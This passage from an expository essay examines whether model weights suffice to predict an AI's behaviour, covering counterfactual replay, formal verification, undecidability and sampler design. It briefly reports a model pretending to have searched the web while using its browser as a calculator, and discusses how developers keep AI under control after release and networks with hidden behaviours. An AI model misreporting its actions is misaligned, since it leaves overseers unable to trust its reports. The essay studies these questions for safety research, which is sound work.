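The system generates the noise for A and Y as it writes, so it can record it. The environment's equation is $Z = f_Z(A, U_Z)$, where $f_Z$ is a simulator of the phone network and $U_Z$ is either the simulator's random seed or a description of the conditions at the time. Nobody can record $U_Z$, because the real measurements came from a real network, not the simulator.

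They therefore have to infer it. They run the simulator many times with known noise and train a separate neural network to work backwards from an action and its measurements to the noise values that could have produced those measurements. To answer "What if I had asked for something else?", they replay the language model on the new prompt with its recorded noise to get the new action. They then run the simulator on that action with the inferred noise and give the simulated measurements to the language model, which writes the new report.

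The steps that use the language model are exact, but the final report isn't, because it describes simulated measurements. Unlike the recorded noise, the inferred noise only identifies conditions under which the simulator would have produced measurements like the real ones. A different simulator could match the same measurements and respond differently to the new action. In this setup, the environment responds only once before the report. But in the refund case, any error in the customer's simulated reply could change the assistant's next action, and the simulator would then have to respond to that action too.

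### Whether the weights contain the environment as well

A capable agent must have learned something about how its environment works, so perhaps its weights supply the environment terms after all. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of this. They consider an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can pursue any goal made up of at most n sub-goals, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They show that anyone who can query such an agent can recover each transition probability P to within

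$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. Suppose an agent pursues the goal of seeing an outcome more than 6 times in 10 tries rather than the goal of seeing it 6 times or fewer. If the agent is competent, the outcome's probability is likely above about 60%. Repeating this with different goals narrows the estimate.

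The bound is weak for rare events. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.1 for an event of probability 0.5 and about 0.02 for an event of probability 0.01, which is twice the probability itself. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing useful can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only at goals it must achieve in one step. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act randomly, though randomized agents yield a less accurate model.

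This is the best argument against a strict split between known weights and an unknown environment, but most of the split still holds. The proof assumes that the agent performs well in its environment, which nobody can verify from the weights alone because performance depends on both the agent and the environment. Customers also don't have fixed transition probabilities over a finite list of states. Even if they did, the method would recover only those probabilities, which don't determine what this customer would have done.

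### Control in the laboratory and after release

In *AI is easy to control*, Belrose and Pope argued that developers have full control over an AI's "sensory environment". In a comment on Byrnes's post, AI researcher Sam Marks questioned how far this goes. Marks agreed that developers have more control over a network's training environment and inputs than anyone has over a human's. But Marks worried most about systems much smarter than any human, which developers would align in a controlled laboratory and then release into the world. Many of these systems' interactions would be hard to monitor, and some would be with other AI systems.

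In the trajectory formula, a developer in a laboratory controls both the agent terms and the environment terms. She can write the customer's replies herself, or restore a saved environment and try again. After release, she still has the agent terms, but the environment terms now depend on strangers. If the other party to the conversation is another company's AI, its weights may determine its replies, but she doesn't have those weights.

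Belrose, replying to Byrnes in the same discussion, argued that control of an AI's inputs matters a great deal. Even if the AI keeps learning, developers can cut its reasoning short, return it to an earlier state, or test it in different environments. This is a good reason to expect laboratory experiments to be informative, but it doesn't answer Marks, because developers still have to choose which environments to test and may omit the ones that matter after release.

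One way to narrow the gap is to test models on real inputs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write only the next response. This avoids the problem of the diverging log, because the method never needs the user's reaction to the new response. For many kinds of misbehaviour, its forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the rates after release.

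Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate of how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. They found that the largest errors came mostly from differences between the test environment and the real one, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This seems to support the view that the environment is the main unknown, but they suspect the main cause was a difference in their own sampling software, which they have since fixed. In early tests, simulating several turns of conversation also didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. An unknown environment may therefore matter more for how one long episode would have gone than for the overall rate of a behaviour.

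The problem is harder to avoid for agents that use tools, because rebuilding the exact state of every outside system may be infeasible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. Giving the imitating model the original log helped, but it helped less when the unreleased model's actions differed greatly from those in the log.

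### Proofs about outcomes

Researchers in formal verification, the field that proves properties of computer systems mathematically, disagree about the same question. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against the specification within the world model.

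They include the world model because a proof without one can cover only the relation between a system's inputs and its outputs. Such a proof could show that the assistant never issues a refund above £100. Proving that no customer with a broken kettle ends up out of pocket requires a description of customers, banks and couriers, because that claim is about outcomes.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody can describe the environment accurately enough for strong guarantees against the most serious threats. Engineers proved that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but this didn't guarantee a successful landing. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions. Dickson says that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating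 a whole human body for years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A chatbot's developers don't know who will read its answers, so they can't tell which minds they would have to model.

Dickson adds that an analyst with a perfect set of equations would still need data about the starting conditions, which correspond to the noise values in a causal model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this in a footnote about physics, and say that people would have to infer the missing facts from observations.

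To the objection that the world is too complex to model, they reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 95% for 50 steps but only 37% for 1,000. They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But this shows at most that the AI could have such a model, and people would still have to obtain one they could check.

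*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written in 2025 by one of the paper's co-authors, gives a fuller reply. It argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as everything in it is true. A model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof without predicting the temperature. One could guarantee that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, without simulating a body. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but that loss is acceptable in return for a guarantee. If observations after release contradict the model, a monitor can switch to a simpler backup system.

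This answers the demand for exactness, but each simplified model still has to be true. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compared what one such proposal requires of biology to a thousand years of progress. The 2025 reply concedes that the approach suits neither chatbots nor problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for electrical grids and supply chains. For an assistant that deals with customers, human psychology is the part that matters, and one reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would construct a simplified but true model of it.

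The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on this approach through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. In April 2025, ARIA (2025) planned to build "gatekeepers" that would check AI agents against a formal world model of each application, with a focus on computer-controlled physical systems. In November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced a move towards general tools for mathematical assurance, with a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a demonstration. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main area of application.

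The programme's new director, Nora Ammann, set out the revised plan in May 2026. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialized AI models to building tools, and it intends to return to physical systems as those tools mature. ARIA didn't say that world models had failed, so the change doesn't prove Dickson's view, though it postpones the demonstrations that could have refuted it. Cybersecurity is also an easier case for world models, because much of a program's environment is other software, whose code people can read.

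A model of the customer in which she may send any message is certainly true. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this kind of model, in which a person's behaviour is a set of possibilities without probabilities and the verifier must check every one. In the most extreme version, the proof covers all possible worlds and needs no world model. The shop could then try to prove that its assistant never issues a refund above £100, whatever anyone writes to it. The shop would not need to know anything about its customers to prove this, but it would need to know what the network does on every possible message.

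## The view that the difficulty is computing behaviour over unseen inputs

On this view, the main uncertainty about a network is how it behaves on inputs that nobody has run, and the obstacle is computation. For example, a shop may want to prove that its assistant never issues a refund above £100. The weights determine the assistant's response to every possible message, and the shop can calculate any one response by running the network. But having the weights doesn't tell the shop what all those responses are without further computation.

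The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example of this gap in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Someone at Meta has a complete record of Facebook friendships and has to find 300 users who are all friends with each other. Even with this record, nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try.

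### One run or every run

A single-case question is about what a model does on one fully specified input over a finite run. "Would the assistant have issued the refund if the customer's second sentence had been missing?" is an example, and a replay answers it. An all-inputs question is about what the model does on every input in some set, for example "Does the assistant ever issue a refund above £100?" Most safety properties raise all-inputs questions, because they usually require that a system never do something.

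One bad run refutes the claim that the shop's assistant never does something, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the same input again. A good run shows only what the assistant does on that input, so after a million good runs the shop still doesn't know how the assistant behaves on inputs it hasn't tried.

A question about a single incident can also concern many inputs. Suppose an assistant deleted a customer's files. It is a single-case question whether the assistant would still have deleted them under a specific different wording of the request, but an all-inputs question whether any wording would have saved them.

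### Counting the inputs

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{10}$, or about $9.8 \times 10^{46}$, possible ten-token prompts. A computer that ran the model a trillion times a second would take about $3 \times 10^{27}$ years to try them all, far longer than the universe's age of about $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years.

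Ten tokens make one short sentence. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible prompts by 50,000, so a computer a million times faster could cover every eleven-token prompt in the same time, but not every twelve-token prompt. For prompts of 1,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts has 4,699 digits.

Most of these prompts are gibberish, and the shop may care only about messages that a person might type. If only 100 tokens were plausible at each position, the computer could try every ten-token prompt in about three years, but trying every twenty-token prompt would take $3 \times 10^{20}$ years.

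### Covering many inputs at once

We can answer a question about all inputs without trying them one at a time. The small network from earlier has $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $y = 2h_1 - 3h_2 + 0.5$. Suppose each input can be any number from 0 to 1. There are infinitely many inputs, but each ReLU unit is either on, passing its total through, or off, giving 0. Once we fix which units are on, $y$ is a linear formula, and its lowest and highest values are easy to find.

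| Units that are on | Formula for y | Lowest y | Highest y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| h1 only | 2(x1 + x2) − 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| h2 only | 0.5 − 3(x1 − x2) | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | −x1 + 5x2 − 1.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

These four cases prove that y stays between −2.5 and 2.5 on every allowed input, including those nobody will ever run. The amount of computation now depends on the number of on-off patterns, which can also become too large to check one by one. Two units have four patterns, while 300 units have $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Many of those patterns may be impossible, and some methods can rule out large groups of them at once. But no method is likely to keep the computation manageable for every network.

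### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a program for verifying ReLU networks. The problem it tackles is to decide whether any input in an allowed set makes a given network produce an output in a set of interest, with both sets defined by linear inequalities. If the outputs of interest are the forbidden ones, the network is safe exactly when the answer is no. Katz and colleagues argued that this problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them.

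NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the certificate can be an on-off pattern, because linear programming, a standard method, can quickly determine whether any input fits a given pattern. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a way to solve it quickly would yield a way to solve every other problem in NP quickly. Finding a large group of mutual friends is another NP-complete problem. Nobody knows of a short certificate that works for every "no", so proving that a network is safe may be much harder than exposing an unsafe one.

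The proof of hardness turns logical formulas into networks. Sälzer and Lange's example is

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D),

and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes the whole formula true. This problem, for formulas whose clauses have three terms each, is called 3-SAT, and it is NP-complete. Let the network's inputs a, b, c and d be 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not A" becomes 1 − a. Each clause then needs one ReLU unit.

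| Clause | What the network computes |
| --- | --- |
| A or B or C | 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) |
| not A or B or not C | 1 − ReLU(a + c − b − 1) |
| not B or C or D | 1 − ReLU(b − c − d) |

Each result is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, and the output y is their sum. If A and C are true and the others false, the second clause is false and y = 2. If only A is true, y = 3, so the formula can be true.

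A network's inputs can also be fractions, which would spoil the translation. With every input at 1/2, every clause gives 1, whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues added units that were meant to exclude fractions, but Sälzer and Lange showed that those units let some through. For each input x, their replacement computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac{1}{2} - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}) - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

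which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The formula can be true exactly when some input gives y = 3 and makes every z equal to 0.

The same recipe turns a formula with 1,000 clauses into a network with a few thousand units. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore give a fast way to solve every formula, and hence every problem in NP. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is at least as hard as any in NP even for networks with a single layer of ReLU units and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). But the problem becomes easy if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, since that also limits the number of patterns.

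### What these results assume

NP-completeness makes verification hard only if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved it, and Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

A stronger assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, has already failed. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as $2^{cn}$, for some constant c above 0. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved it with an AI-generated algorithm, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with another. Any argument that relied on the hypothesis to show that verification must take exponential time has lost its support. But Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time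 Refutation* (2026) that the hypothesis's consequences could still be true, and that the algorithm gives nothing new for many other NP problems.

OpenAI's algorithm also doesn't help anyone solve real formulas. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it is just an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

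### Precision and context length in transformers

The ReLU networks in these proofs take a fixed number of inputs, while a language model takes texts of many different lengths. Most language models are transformers, networks that use a step called attention to combine information from different positions in a text. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied transformer encoders, which read a whole text and return one answer. They asked the simplest question about all inputs, which is whether the encoder "accepts" at least one text, meaning that it outputs 1. The difficulty of answering this depends on how precise the encoder's arithmetic is and how long the text can be.

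| Arithmetic | Length of text | Can an algorithm always find the answer? | Difficulty in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | Unlimited | No | Undecidable |
| Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | Unlimited | No | Undecidable |
| Any that a computer can carry out | At most n tokens | Yes | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed number of bits | Unlimited | Yes | NEXPTIME-hard |

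NEXPTIME resembles NP, but its certificates can be exponentially long. Texts of at most n tokens have two entries because the size of the problem can be measured by n itself or by the number of digits in n. If n is a million, a certificate of a million tokens is no longer than n, but it is far longer than the seven digits needed to write n.

When the length is unlimited, a text can spell out an entire computation, and the transformer only has to check that each step follows from the previous one. Sälzer and colleagues prove undecidability using tiling puzzles, whose solutions can record such a computation. To do the check, the transformer must tell distant positions apart. With a fixed number of bits, the labels for positions eventually repeat or stop changing, and the attention step can't distinguish enough cases. Any extremely long text that the transformer accepts then contains stretches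 that one can delete without changing the result. So if the transformer accepts any text, it also accepts one below a certain length, and a search only has to cover texts up to that length.

The undecidability proofs use a version of attention that considers only the highest-scoring positions, and Sälzer and colleagues don't know whether the proofs carry over to the smoother version in common use. The difficulty also varies with the type of attention. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) found that when attention picks out exactly one position at a time, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete even with fixed precision. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer with exponentially large memory can solve.

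The difficulty arises because a small transformer can recognise a very long count. One of Bergsträßer and colleagues' example transformers accepts only texts that number their entries 0000, 0001 and so on up to 1111, with a letter after each number and rules about which letters can follow each other. Any accepted text has 96 symbols. A version with 40-digit numbers would need only a somewhat larger transformer, but its shortest accepted text would have about 46 trillion symbols. Bergsträßer and colleagues use such texts to simulate a computer's memory, which lets them construct transformers whose shortest accepted text grows like $2^{2^N}$ while the transformer's size grows only like a power of N, so no tester would come across such a text.

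The NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE results don't rely on P ≠ NP, because theorists have proved that no fast method solves every case of problems this hard. But the results require very long texts, and a deployed language model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. The number of possible inputs is therefore finite, although for a window of a million tokens that number has about 4.7 million digits.

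### Intractable or undecidable

A problem is intractable if every method takes too long to be practical. It is undecidable if no method gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time. Questions about how a fixed network behaves on all inputs are decidable if both the inputs and the length of a run are limited, because a program can try every input in turn and then stop, as the search that takes $3 \times 10^{27}$ years does.

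Questions about an agent's behaviour can be undecidable. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision can't carry out every computation, and can't even correctly evaluate arithmetic expressions of unlimited length. But it also proves that a system that calls such transformers in a loop, with a memory and simple tools, can compute anything a computer program can.

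Rice's theorem (1953) then rules out any algorithm that decides, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which is easy to adapt to the shop. For any program M, we can build an agent that runs M in its memory and issues a £1,000 refund if M ever finishes. The agent breaks the £100 limit exactly when M finishes. An algorithm that could decide whether any given agent ever breaks the limit could therefore also decide whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. If such an algorithm existed, a program could run it on its own code and then do the opposite of what the algorithm predicted.

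*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends the argument to agents that interact with an environment, treating the random numbers as one more input. The environment in this proof is a program that a computer can simulate, so questions about an agent's behaviour can be undecidable even when its environment is completely known.

What flips the answer from decidable to undecidable is the assumption that a system able to run any program has no limit on either its memory or its run time. A limit on just one of them makes the question decidable again:

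- If the agent must stop after a million steps, it can read and write only a limited amount in that time, so the number of possible runs is finite.
- If it can run for ever but has only a terabyte of memory, it has a finite number of possible states. A checker can work through every state that the agent could reach under any incoming messages, and then stop. The number of states has about 2.4 trillion digits, though, so this is no help in practice.

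Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, conclude from Rice's theorem that developers should build alignment into a model's architecture instead of checking arbitrary models afterwards. They also propose requiring every model to stop after finitely many steps, but this isn't quite enough to make the question decidable. Sälzer and colleagues' transformers with exact arithmetic stop on every text, yet the question about them is still undecidable, because their runs get longer with the text and the text can be any length. A single limit on the number of steps has to cover all runs. Even then, the question can be intractable, as it is for the network in the ten-token count, which finishes each run almost at once.

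Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every agent, but the shop needs a proof about only one. A few lines of ordinary code in its payment software can reject any refund above £100, which guarantees the limit whatever the network does. A check that the assistant never misleads a customer would be much harder to write.

### Uncomputed answers and non-identifiable ones

The coin's observer couldn't choose between her two models because both were consistent with the data. In the shop's case, the assistant's weights and code determine whether it ever issues a refund above £100, but nobody has worked out the answer.

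If a computer had no limits on speed or memory, the shop could use it to compute a yes-or-no answer from the weights, but the coin's observer could still conclude from all her data only that the probability is somewhere between 0 and 1.

The same is true of undecidable questions. An agent with given code either breaks the refund limit on some input or never does. Rice's theorem means no single method can find the answer for every agent, but each agent still has only one correct answer.

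When a tester says she is 99% sure that the assistant never breaks the limit, she is expressing what philosophers call logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something that follows from what she already knows. The lender's 71% instead reflected uncertainty about a random number that nobody had recorded, so more calculation could not have improved it. Both kinds of uncertainty are equally real for a shop that has to decide next week whether to release its assistant, but they need different remedies. The lender should have kept better records, while the shop needs a better algorithm or a network that is easier to analyse.

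### The networks that training produces

The usual reply is that worst-case results are weak evidence about real networks. The networks in Sälzer and Lange's proof encode logical formulas, and there is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to produce them. More generally, Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could be true while practical solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about. Worst-case theory can also advance without improving practice. The October algorithm overturned a central hypothesis about 3-SAT, yet Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it will never beat the standard method in practical solvers.

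Verifiers for ReLU networks benefit from the same gap. Katz and colleagues' program puts off deciding whether each unit is on or off, and in many cases, according to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), it never has to split the problem into those two possibilities. Katz and colleagues used it to check properties of a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, with networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could analyse. The small network shows one way a split can be unnecessary. If we add the earlier unit $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, the number of on-off combinations doubles to eight. But if each input is between 0 and 1, their sum is never more than 2, so $h_3$ is always off and the original four cases are still enough.

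This reply refutes any argument that infers directly from NP-completeness that a particular trained network is impossible to verify. Whether the network is easy to verify still depends on how well verifiers perform on networks of that size and kind. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks can also have behaviours that nobody can feasibly find by inspecting their weights.

Training can also make questions about a model's behaviour hard to answer simply by making the model capable. Suppose a customer pastes in a formula with 300 variables and a list of true and false values, and asks the assistant whether those values make the formula true. A good assistant can check this, perhaps by running code. Working out whether any list of values would get a "yes" means solving the satisfiability problem, which may be extremely hard for some formulas, even if the assistant's training was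 ordinary. The shop doesn't need to answer that question to prove its refund limit, so the difficulty of verifying a network depends on the property as well as the weights.

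## Whether weights are enough: sampling, numerical variation and changing state

A language model's weights give only a probability for each possible output. Which output appears also depends on the sampler, on how the hardware rounds its arithmetic, and on whatever else the system has stored. This makes a single-case question harder than it looked, even though an owner with the weights and a complete record can replay the run.

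### Three samplers with the same probabilities

Suppose a customer makes a doubtful request, and the shop's assistant can comply, ask a question or refuse. To keep things simple, each reply is a single token. The weights give these probabilities for the prompt that the shop used and for an altered one with a warning about fraud:

| | Comply | Ask | Refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual prompt | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
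| Altered prompt | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The assistant complied. The shop wants to know what it would have done under the altered prompt with the same luck.

A simple sampler lays the replies end to end between 0 and 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability, and draws one random number to pick a reply. Suppose the order is comply, ask, refuse. Under the actual prompt, "comply" runs from 0 to 0.5, and the assistant complied, so the number must have been below 0.5. Under the altered prompt, "comply" runs from 0 to 0.3 and "ask" from 0.3 to 0.8. With the same random number, the assistant would have complied with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and asked with probability 0.4, and it could not have refused.

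If the order is comply, refuse, ask, then "refuse" covers the range from 0.3 to 0.5 under the altered prompt. The assistant would then have complied with probability 0.6 and refused with probability 0.4, and it could not have asked.

The Gumbel-max sampler gives each reply its own random number. It draws u between 0 and 1 for each reply, turns it into noise with the formula $g = -\log(-\log u)$, adds the noise to the logarithm of the reply's probability, and picks the highest total. Over many draws, each reply comes up exactly as often as its probability requires. Here is one possible draw:

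| | Comply | Ask | Refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Total, actual prompt | −0.29 | −0.90 | −1.51 |
| Total, altered prompt | −0.80 | −0.39 | −1.51 |

With this noise, the assistant complies under the actual prompt and asks under the altered one. Other noise values also make it comply under the actual prompt, and some of those make it refuse under the altered one. To get the probabilities of its responses to the altered prompt, we have to average over all the noise values that make it comply under the actual prompt.

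The calculation is shorter if we treat picking the highest total as the equivalent process of giving each reply an exponential random number E, dividing it by the reply's probability and picking the lowest result. "Comply" is picked under both prompts if $E_{ask} > \tfrac{5}{3}E_{comply}$ and $E_{refuse} > \tfrac{2}{3}E_{comply}$, which happens with probability $1/(1 + \tfrac{5}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}) = 0.3$. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of complying in the first place gives 0.6. A similar calculation gives 1/15 for "refuse", which leaves 1/3 for "ask".

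| Sampler | Comply | Ask | Refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One number, order comply, ask, refuse | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| One number, order comply, refuse, ask | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1/15 |
| Any of these with fresh random numbers | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The last row is what the shop would find by running the altered prompt many times. It doesn't take into account that the assistant complied, so it doesn't answer the question about this customer.

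For any single prompt, a given reply is equally likely under all three samplers, so testing one prompt at a time could never show which sampler the shop uses. Reading the weights wouldn't show it either, so someone who knew every weight but not the sampler couldn't say whether the altered prompt might have led to a refusal.

### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, showed that knowing every probability exactly may not be enough to identify a counterfactual. In their example, four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and an intervention changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose outcome 2 happened without the intervention. With the intervention, the result would certainly have been outcome 3 if the sampler goes through the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but outcome 4 if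 the order is 1, 2, 4, 3.

The switch to outcome 3 is strange, because the intervention made that outcome less likely and left the probability of outcome 2 alone. Oberst and Sontag therefore proposed a condition called counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i happened, and an intervention changes the probabilities from p to p′. The outcome could have been j instead only if the intervention multiplied j's probability by more than it multiplied i's:

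$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

In the example, the intervention multiplies the probability of outcome 2 by 1, outcome 3 by 0.83 and outcome 4 by 2.5. So outcome 2 could have become outcome 4 but not outcome 3. Oberst and Sontag proved that Gumbel-max always satisfies the condition. Here, Gumbel-max keeps outcome 2 with probability 0.77 and switches to outcome 4 with probability 0.23.

When there are only two outcomes, all stable samplers give the same answer. The lender's model could only approve or refuse, so they all give the 71% calculated earlier for its case. With three outcomes, they may give different answers. The altered fraud prompt multiplies the probability of "comply" by 0.6, "ask" by 1.67 and "refuse" by 1, so an assistant that complied could have switched to either of the other replies. All three samplers are stable for this pair of prompts, but they give different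 probabilities for a refusal.

Oberst and Sontag modelled patients with sepsis, whose underlying mechanism nobody can inspect, so Gumbel-max was an assumption that no data could test. But a company can read or replace the code of its own assistant's sampler. If it installs a Gumbel-max sampler, it knows how the assistant turns noise into replies.

### Recording the noise

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built such a sampler for two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. Gumbel-max uses a noise value for every token in the vocabulary at every step, and storing them all would take a lot of space. Their software instead saves the state of the random number generator at each step, which is only a handful of integers, and regenerates the noise from it when needed.

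Saving only the generator's starting seed wouldn't be enough. Suppose an investigator changes the tenth token of a model's output and lets the model continue from there. If she restarts the generator with the same seed, the random numbers that originally chose the first token will now choose the eleventh. If she instead restores the state saved just before the eleventh token, that token and the later ones will use their original random numbers.

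In one test, Llama wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and ends up alone. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh noise, the story changed after a few words. When the model reused the noise recorded from the first story, the next sentence stayed the same, but the story soon diverged, and Maeve was reunited with a lost love. The new name had slightly changed the probabilities of later words, and eventually one of these changes was enough to switch a word, so the recorded noise was then applied to a different text.

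In a larger test, Chatzi and colleagues used 2,000 questions from real users. They changed one token in each answer, once in the first half and once in the second, and had the models continue from that point. Continuations that reused the recorded noise were closer to the original answers than continuations with fresh noise. This was also true when they repeated the test on Llama with a sampler that reads the vocabulary in a fixed order, but the new texts were less like the originals than with Gumbel-max. The choice of sampler therefore affects the counterfactual texts of real models, as it did in the three-reply example.

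Chatzi and colleagues also had the models invent census records, then changed each person's sex and replayed the rest of the record. In Llama's original records, men and women had the same median income. But most of the men would have had the same income or less if they had been recorded as female, and most of the women would have had the same income or more if they had been recorded as male. The expected average change in income follows from the model's probabilities and would be the same for any sampler, but how many people's incomes would have fallen depends on how the sampler uses its noise.

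### Inferring the noise afterwards

Most logs contain the text but not the noise used to sample it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* gives a way to infer that noise. At each position, the token in the text must have had the highest total of score and noise. The algorithm draws a random value for this highest total, then draws totals for all the other tokens from Gumbel distributions cut off at that value. Subtracting the model's scores leaves noise that would have produced the same text. Many sets of noise values would do so, and each run gives only one sample from the possible counterfactuals.

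The experiments used this method to look for side effects of editing a model. One edit changed GPT2-XL, an older language model, so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. The original model continued 500 openings of random Wikipedia sentences, and the edited model then replayed these continuations with the inferred noise. An ideal edit would have left these unrelated sentences unchanged, but the new versions differed from the originals by about 10–15%, measured by the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. The original model also wrote 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. In the replays, 54.6% of them named Rome and 45.4% still named Paris. Other details changed too, and in one sentence the Louvre's founding date went from 1308 to 1108.

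The paper calls its results "true" counterfactuals, and Chatzi and colleagues cite it under an earlier title that began with that word. Whether the word is justified depends on which sampler the system used to generate the original text and whether the noise was kept. If the system used Gumbel-max and kept the noise, a replay gives the true counterfactual. If it used Gumbel-max and lost the noise, the algorithm samples from the correct distribution. If it used a different sampler, the algorithm's results are correct for a Gumbel-max system rather than for the system that generated the text.

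The error can be large. If the shop's sampler goes through the replies in the order comply, refuse, ask, there was a 40% chance that the altered prompt would have led to a refusal, whereas the Gumbel method would give about 7%.

The paper argues for Gumbel-max partly from precedent. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people choose by adding random noise to the value of each option and taking the highest. The paper proves in an appendix that if a language model's sampler works this way, with more than two options and independent noise from a single distribution, the noise must be Gumbel noise. This supports Gumbel-max only for samplers that work this way, which excludes those that use a single random number to pick from a list. The paper also acknowledges there that other mechanisms can give different counterfactuals, and that Gumbel-max isn't the only stable one.

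An investigator therefore has to read the sampler's code, because the description "samples from the model's probabilities" fits all three samplers in the example. Two samplers can also be the same mechanism even though their code looks different, as the shortcut with exponential random numbers shows.

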